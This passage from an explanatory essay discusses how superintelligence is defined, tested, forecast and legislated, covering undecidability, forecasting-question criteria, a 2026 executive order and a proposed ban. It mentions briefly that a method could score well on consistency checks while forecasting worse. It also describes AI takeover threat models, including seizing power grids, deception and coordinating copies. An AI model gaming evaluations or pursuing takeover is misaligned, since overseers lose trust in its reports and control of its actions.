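| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed all the measured inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. A developer could use it to get a good mark on the checks, and the mark would then be little evidence of accuracy.

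### What the undecidability result rules out

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) defines a trait as any set of programs. He proves that if a trait depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the trait. Some people draw a stronger conclusion from mathematics, that no test could ever settle whether a machine is superintelligent.

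For superintelligence, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program D can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is superintelligent.
2. Take a superintelligent program S and any other program P. Write a new program Q that first runs P and, if P ever stops, does whatever S would do.
3. If P stops, Q gives the same answers as S, so it is superintelligent. If P runs forever, Q never answers anything, so it is not.
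4. D's verdict on Q therefore reveals whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so D can't exist.

Fox then asks whether intelligence depends only on inputs and outputs. P might take a billion years to stop, and few people would call Q superintelligent if they had to wait that long for its first answer. He conjectures that intelligence requires reasonable speed. Two programs can give the same answers at very different speeds, so the theorem no longer applies on this definition. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) had concluded that intelligence is undecidable, but Fox argues that the question is still open, though he doesn't claim that a decision procedure exists.

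Even where the theorem applies, it concerns a procedure that must work for *every* program. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, despite Turing's result. The theorem also concerns certainty, whereas tests usually supply evidence. A thousand successful forecasts can give us good reason to trust a forecaster without proving that the next forecast will be right.

If "superintelligent" means beating fixed human scores on a finite list of tasks, with a time limit and a scoring rule that a computer can apply, then we can decide whether a program qualifies by running it on every task and adding up the results. Undecidability becomes a problem only when the definition covers infinitely many inputs or allows unlimited time.

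### Aliman's proposal

In *Acentric Intelligence*, Nadisha-Marie Aliman proposes a test for claims to have built a superintelligence. The developers must first disclose all the software and hardware and explain how the system came to work. The system must then produce several new scientific explanations in succession, each changing how people understand the universe, faster than human civilisation as a whole could. Any person willing to take part can be a judge, but she rules out automated marking.

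Aliman predicts that no algorithm can pass, because she thinks only conscious beings can reliably produce such explanations. She accepts that a system that passed would count against her view.

Using all of civilisation as the benchmark avoids the problem of a system surpassing an individual but not a group. The disclosure would also help, since it could reveal that people had supplied the new idea. But on the capability view, a company that kept its system secret could still have built a superintelligence, even though it had not shown that it had.

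The judging is the weakest part of Aliman's test. Her criteria for a better explanation include simplicity, boldness and beauty, and people have to agree on how to apply them. Agreement can take decades. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s. A test that depends on such agreement is of little use for measuring a machine that is supposed to be faster than humanity. A system could also cure most diseases and still fail the test because it hadn't changed anyone's picture of the universe.

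### Strategy, ethics and taste

Some questions can't be settled by a game result, an event, a proof or an experiment. This is true of some strategic questions but not others. A retailer can use a machine's prices in 250 shops and its managers' prices in another 250, and compare the profits. But a government that follows a machine's plan for avoiding a war can't go back and try its ministers' plan, so if peace holds, it can't know whether peace would have held anyway.

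Forecasts about what would follow from a decision have the same difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result can happen, so nobody can observe what the market would have done under the other. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Models that are good at forecasts people can check may therefore not be good at advising on decisions.

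Pesce illustrates the danger with Herodotus's story of Croesus, king of Lydia, who tested seven oracles by having messengers ask what he was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, and the oracle at Delphi answered correctly. Croesus then asked whether to attack Persia. The oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire, so he attacked, but the empire he destroyed was his own. His test was good, but it didn't help him interpret the oracle's advice.

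Still, there is presumably a fact about which plan would have kept the peace, even if nobody can discover it. An adviser's ability at strategy therefore doesn't depend on us, and it could be superhuman without our being able to tell.

Ethical decisions are harder to check. Fluri and colleagues looked at decisions about whether to release suspects on bail. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released, and people who agree about the risk may still disagree about what is fair. A consistency check can help a little. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record, which is hard to defend on any theory of justice. But a judge could be perfectly consistent and still be cruel. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a machine could be better than us at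 finding them, though we might not recognise its answers as better. If there are no such facts, a machine can be "morally superhuman" only according to somebody's values.

In matters of taste, it is least clear that an observer can be wrong. We could ask thousands of readers to compare a machine's novels with the best human ones, without telling them which is which. If the machine won every time, it would be superhuman at pleasing those readers, and anyone could repeat the test. But suppose Ben loves one of the novels, which describes a father's grief, and likes it less after learning that a machine wrote it. He hasn't found a mistake in the book. If part of what he valued was the thought that someone had lived through that grief, both of his judgments may have been right when he made them.

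## How forecasts and laws fix the meaning of the word

A forecasting platform eventually has to score its questions, and a court has to convict or acquit, even when people disagree about what a word means. Suppose Ben bets Clara $100 that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2030. On the last day, one machine far surpasses everyone at mathematics, medicine and engineering but is only average at negotiation. Ben thinks it meets Bostrom's definition, because "virtually all domains" allows for exceptions. Clara thinks negotiation is too big an exception. They agree on every fact about the machine, so more testing won't settle the bet.

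A forecasting question should come with written *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether it has come out true or false. Different people who apply the criteria should get the same answer, even if the criteria don't capture everything people mean by a word. Three common approaches are to name the tests a system must pass, to say how it must compare with human experts, and to appoint a panel to decide by vote.

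### Named tests

Metaculus uses named tests for the question "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" This question is about a weak form of AGI, not superintelligence. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust test of common-sense reasoning such as WinoGrande
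- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain, for example, its reasoning on an SAT problem. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus's list of AGI questions was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters.

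That is surprisingly late. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, and Ho and colleagues' formula predicts that GPT-5 would score 93 per cent on WinoGrande. The obstacle may be the test conditions rather than the tasks. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and few developers have reason to enter a model in a defunct contest and teach it a 1980s video game. So the forecast may be partly about whether anyone will run the tests as written.

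Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system", which also concerns AGI, has a harder list of requirements. They include a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, exam questions from many fields, programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from the instructions. The median forecast, from about 1,900 people, was October 2032.

A third Metaculus question is about how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, defined as a system that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. This standard is lower than most definitions of superintelligence, since a system could meet it by equalling the best people without surpassing them. The answer also depends on which system counts as the first AGI. Suppose the superintelligence appears in June 2031, and "task" covers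 only intellectual work. If the first AGI is the weakly general system, and it arrived in August 2028, the interval is 34 months. If the first AGI is the robot that can build the Ferrari, and it arrives in October 2032, superintelligence comes 16 months before AGI.

### Comparison with experts

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines an ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This gives a definite meaning to "far exceeds", which Bostrom left vague.

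Chess illustrates roughly how strict this requirement is, because players have ratings that predict their results. The best player is rated about 2,850 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500, a gap of 350 points. An ASI would need a rating of 3,550, which is 700 points above the best player. The standard rating formula predicts that the best player will score about 88 per cent of the points against the typical grandmaster, and the ASI about 98 per cent against the best player.

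Most jobs have no such ratings, so the answer depends on the scale. Suppose the median doctor gets 70 per cent of difficult diagnoses right and the best doctor gets 90 per cent. The gap is 20 points, and an ASI twice that far above the best doctor would have to be right 130 per cent of the time, which is impossible. If we use odds instead, the best doctor's odds of being right (9 to 1) are about 3.9 times the median doctor's (7 to 3). Doubling that gap means multiplying the best doctor's odds by 3.9 twice, so the ASI would need odds of about 134 to 1, or 99.3 per cent. Neither scale is wrong, so anyone using this definition has to choose a scale for each task in advance.

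*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, defines high-level machine intelligence as arriving "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It doesn't call this superintelligence, and a machine that was slightly better and slightly cheaper at everything would qualify. But the standard is stricter than most definitions of ASI in that it covers physical work and cost, so a machine that surpassed every living scientist would not qualify if it were a worse or more expensive plumber than a human.

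### The verdict of a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its main question describes AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but the answer depends on whether most of the panellists agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median probability of 80 per cent that they will agree before 2100. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

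If there is an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40 per cent. This figure is rough because medians from a group don't combine exactly. A headline that says "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the condition and makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

A forecaster has to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks the panellists will take ten years to admit it should answer 2040. Such a delay is possible, because people have often stopped counting an ability as intelligence once a machine had it.

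A panel can be an instrument for detecting a capability, as a jury is for detecting guilt, so relying on its members' opinions need not concede the observer view. A jury's verdict settles whether a defendant goes to prison, but it doesn't determine whether he committed the crime. Once the Forecasting Research Institute has chosen its panel, anyone can count the votes, and Ben's impression matters only if he is a member. This method is close to Proudfoot's reading of Turing, with panellists in place of average interrogators. It also lets Ben and Clara bet without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.

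### One system under three rules

These rules differ in what they define as well as in how they decide. To see the effect of the deciding alone, imagine that somebody writes a rule of each kind for superintelligence and applies all three to a system called Quill:

- *Named tests:* the system must beat the best human result in five contests, in mathematics, programming, Go, forecasting and medical diagnosis.
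- *Comparison with experts:* the system must meet the AI Futures Project's standard in at least 95 of 100 cognitive tasks.
- *Panel:* most of 101 experts must agree that the system is superintelligent.

Quill wins all five contests, so it is superintelligent by the named tests. It beats the best human in 97 of the 100 tasks, but by a large enough margin in only 60, so it fails the comparison with experts. In March, 56 of the 101 panellists vote yes. In April, the developer publishes logs showing that Quill makes 5,000 attempts at each task, and eight of the 56 change their minds. The vote is now 48 to 53 against, so Quill is no longer superintelligent by the panel's verdict.

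Quill is the same machine throughout. The tests and the comparison give different results because they use different standards, and an extra contest or a smaller required lead could make the results match. The panel changed its verdict because its members learned something. On the capability view, at least one of its two votes was mistaken, while on the observer view both could be correct. Bets on the panel's verdict pay out under either view, but they would have been clearer if they had specified which month's vote counted.

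### How much of the spread in dates comes from definitions

| Question | What it concerns | How it is decided | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | weak AGI | four named tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | AGI | harder named tests, including a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | agreement of most panellists | 2047 or 2050, if before 2100 |
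| AI Impacts, every task | high-level machine intelligence | comparison with workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | full automation of labour | comparison with workers | 2116 |

None of these is a date for superintelligence. Estimating one would require adding an interval, and the result would then depend on two definitions.

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023. The researchers answered different versions of the question, chosen at random. One version was about machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the other was about machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The dates are 69 years apart, and they are in the wrong order. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. The researchers can't have had 69 years'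 worth of different beliefs about machines, because chance decided who got which question. The difference must come from how the questions led them to think. (The version about occupations first asked about particular jobs, which may have reminded people how hard some of them are.)

Metaculus's forecast of August 2028 and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 are about 22 years apart. Switching from Metaculus's weak list to its harder one, with much the same kind of forecaster, accounts for about four years. The institute's experts and superforecasters are different groups who answered the same question, and their forecasts differ by only three years. This suggests that definitions matter a good deal, but we can't calculate their exact share because Metaculus's forecasters never answered the institute's question. Definitions could explain anything from about four of the 22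 years to nearly all of them. Some of the rest may be error. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Executive Order 14434

A law needs a rule for deciding cases even more than a bet does, because people have to know in advance whether they are breaking it. American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to tell what it forbids. But the first American text on "Super Intelligence" so far only changes the government's vocabulary, which requires a much less precise rule.

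On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The full text, which Hindustan Times printed, defines the new term the same way that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already defines "artificial intelligence". That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including spam filters and programs that recommend films.

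According to the order's opening section, the change is justified because today's systems amplify human ingenuity, let Americans achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field, and "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. At the United Nations that month, Trump objected that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of people preferred stricter limits on the technology.

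Several people object to the name. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that it was already a term of art. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Billy Binion, a reporter for the magazine *Reason*, who compares the president's insistence on it to the language policing that conservatives criticise in progressives. The former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would disregard anyone who used it.

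The claim about what people once envisioned is partly about impressions, since it compares the systems with earlier expectations. It is also historically doubtful, because the scientists who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and Good described his ultraintelligent machine ten years later. The claims about science and medicine concern capabilities, and some of them are true of some systems. But "Super Intelligence" is only a label for now, because no capability affects which systems the order covers, and the order would apply to the same programs if Trump had chosen another term.

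That could change. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a federal definition that reflects the capabilities in the opening section. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by then, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal must be published. It also notes that only Congress can change the statutory meaning and that the order places no obligations on private parties.

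Anyone drafting the definition will face the same choices as forecasters. "Amplifying human ingenuity" also describes a microscope. "Achieving what was previously impossible" is easier to test, provided the law sets a date and a way to determine what was impossible before it. The choice could also change which systems a law covers. Suppose a law requires companies to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence" in hiring, and Congress replaces that term with one that covers only systems capable of transforming science. Companies would no longer have to disclose a simple program that rejects job applications, even though nobody had decided it was harmless.

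On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. He said its chairman shared his liking for "ACCURACY in language", as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports. He didn't specify who would have to use the term. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

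### The proposed ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses nearly the same word for something much narrower. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.

The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. The first version, in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which would include AGI. The announcement came on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify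 as AGI. If it did qualify, the sponsors' wording would have banned a product going on sale that week.

By 23 September, the sponsors' press release described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only equals people no longer qualifies on this ground. But "most" is weaker than "virtually all", and neither the summary nor the press release specifies which humans the system must exceed. Some current models may be close to qualifying if the comparison is with an average adult, but they are probably far from it if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field or with the large groups of experts in DeepMind's threshold.

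Under the second part of the Act's definition, an AI that doesn't meet the first part still counts as superintelligent if it can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A program could be hopeless at everything except designing viruses, but good enough at that to kill nearly everybody. Sotos would call it a savant, and no definition from Good onwards would include it, but under the Act it could be an artificial superintelligence.

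That may not be a mistake, since laws often define words to suit their purpose. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a tomato is a vegetable for the purpose of import duties. The Act is meant to stop people from building what Sen. Bernie Sanders' office calls "machines humans cannot control" in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. For that purpose, a deadly program that can't write a letter is as relevant as a system with exceptional general intelligence. A court could therefore find a system to be superintelligent under the Act without finding that it was very intelligent.

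Both parts describe what a system can do, not how it looks to anyone, so this is a capability definition. It is hard to apply in time, because no one can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try, and finding that a system already has this ability would come too late to stop it from gaining it. The sponsors therefore add two more practical rules.

One is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for these abilities in systems that are far from superintelligent. But the list may be too broad, because even a program that bluffs at poker deceives people.

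The other is a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has safety rules in place. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the head of the department would adjust the figure every year. If each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A company can do this calculation before it starts training, without any benchmark, expert or panel.

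But the threshold measures the computation used to train a system, not the system's capabilities. Epoch AI has estimated that training the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover models like those people were using in 2023. It could also miss capable systems, because better methods get more from the same computing power, and a harness can transform a model's results without further training. The threshold would be an absurd definition of superintelligence, but the Act uses it only to decide which developers must wait. A crude rule may serve that purpose better than an accurate one that nobody can apply.

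Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate exactly a year before Trump's order, took a similar approach. It sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for "advanced" systems, and its definition of artificial superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, as Congress Docket summarises it. A system that answered every question brilliantly but did nothing unless asked might therefore fall outside that definition.

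### Reasons for and against a ban

The Act resembles a 2025 public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", according to a summary of another bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Both conditions depend on what people think, which makes them a kind of panel verdict on when to end the prohibition. Whether a system is superintelligent still depends on its performance.

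Crypto News Navigator quotes the institute's reasons, which include economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, and possible human extinction. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the leaders of AI companies continue if they admit they are losing control. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk. He also says that the pause would not cover all AI systems, and that he is excited about AI's potential for medicine.

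The Trump administration, by contrast, wants fewer barriers to innovation, and Trump describes AI as a race with China that America must win. The Standard reports that critics commonly say slowing American developers would make the country less competitive. Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary. Before the sponsors introduced the bill, the law firm Pinsent Masons thought it was unlikely to make progress in a Congress with a Republican majority.

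People also disagree about whether a law can use such a contested word. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

He is right that a law can be useful even if it is vague at the edges. Nobody can say exactly how fast is "reckless", but courts convict reckless drivers. They can partly because they have seen thousands of cases, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Individuals also face up to 20 years in prison under the Act. His point about timing supports the precursor rules and the computing threshold better than the definition, since those are the parts that could apply early enough.

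### What companies mean by it

The companies use the word more loosely than the Act does. On the day of the executive order, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter, the accord commits them to internal controls, external audits and board oversight, and is addressed to every company that trains and deploys "frontier models". It therefore concerns the best AI available at any given time. Signing it doesn't commit a company to the claim that any model is superintelligent.

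It is unclear how far the industry will adopt the new name. The Straits Times reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. Brockman, however, used the term AGI in his claim about Astra.

Some companies had adopted the word before the government did. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised people a "personal superintelligence" to help them with their own goals. That November, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Both men expect systems with remarkable abilities, but "personal" and "humanist" describe whom the systems will serve. Neither phrase comes with a test, so if Meta released a good assistant and called it a personal superintelligence,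 nobody could prove the name wrong.

### Weak and overwhelming superintelligence

Some people who work on AI risk expect the meaning of "superintelligence" to keep weakening. One proposal is to accept the looser use and call what they fear most *overwhelming superintelligence*, an AI so far beyond us that it could out-plan all of humanity. "Weak" or "moderate" superintelligence would then cover systems somewhat smarter than any individual. The argument is that most AI systems people will want to discuss in the next few years will be fairly general and superhuman at some things, and people will want a short word for them. Defending the old meaning would take endless effort, but the longer term would keep its meaning because it is too clumsy for anyone to want to borrow.

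Others reply that the plain word already has the right meaning. Until recently, hardly anyone used it for a system that beats most people at a few tasks, which would have included Deep Blue. If specialists give up a term whenever marketers adopt it, they may soon have to replace "overwhelming" too. The executive order strengthens the case for giving up the plain word, though, because when an official document can call a spam filter Super Intelligence, a writer who means something that could out-plan humanity has to add a few words anyway.

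A more substantial objection is that "overwhelming" describes an AI relative to the world's defences. Conquerors have taken over large parts of the world without being much cleverer than the people they defeated, and an AI might do the same through speed, numbers or surprise. Some of the critics therefore prefer "takeover-capable AI", which doesn't mention intelligence. The second part of the Act's definition covers much the same systems under the name "artificial superintelligence".

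Suppose an AI could seize control of most countries' power grids in 2027, but by 2035 engineers have secured the grids so well that the same AI would fail. The AI would no longer be overwhelming, although its intelligence had not changed. Supporters of the term accept this because it shows that people can stay safe either by not building such a system or by making the world harder to overwhelm. The danger depended on how secure the grids were, not on what anyone knew about the AI, so people in 2027 who were unaware of the danger would have been just as exposed to it.

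The term doesn't specify what counts as one system. A company might run a million copies of a moderate superintelligence, none of which could threaten anyone alone, so a regulator who tested one copy at a time would find nothing overwhelming. If the copies can coordinate, it makes more sense to judge them together, like the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. They should then be compared with all the people who could coordinate against them, who number far fewer than eight billion.
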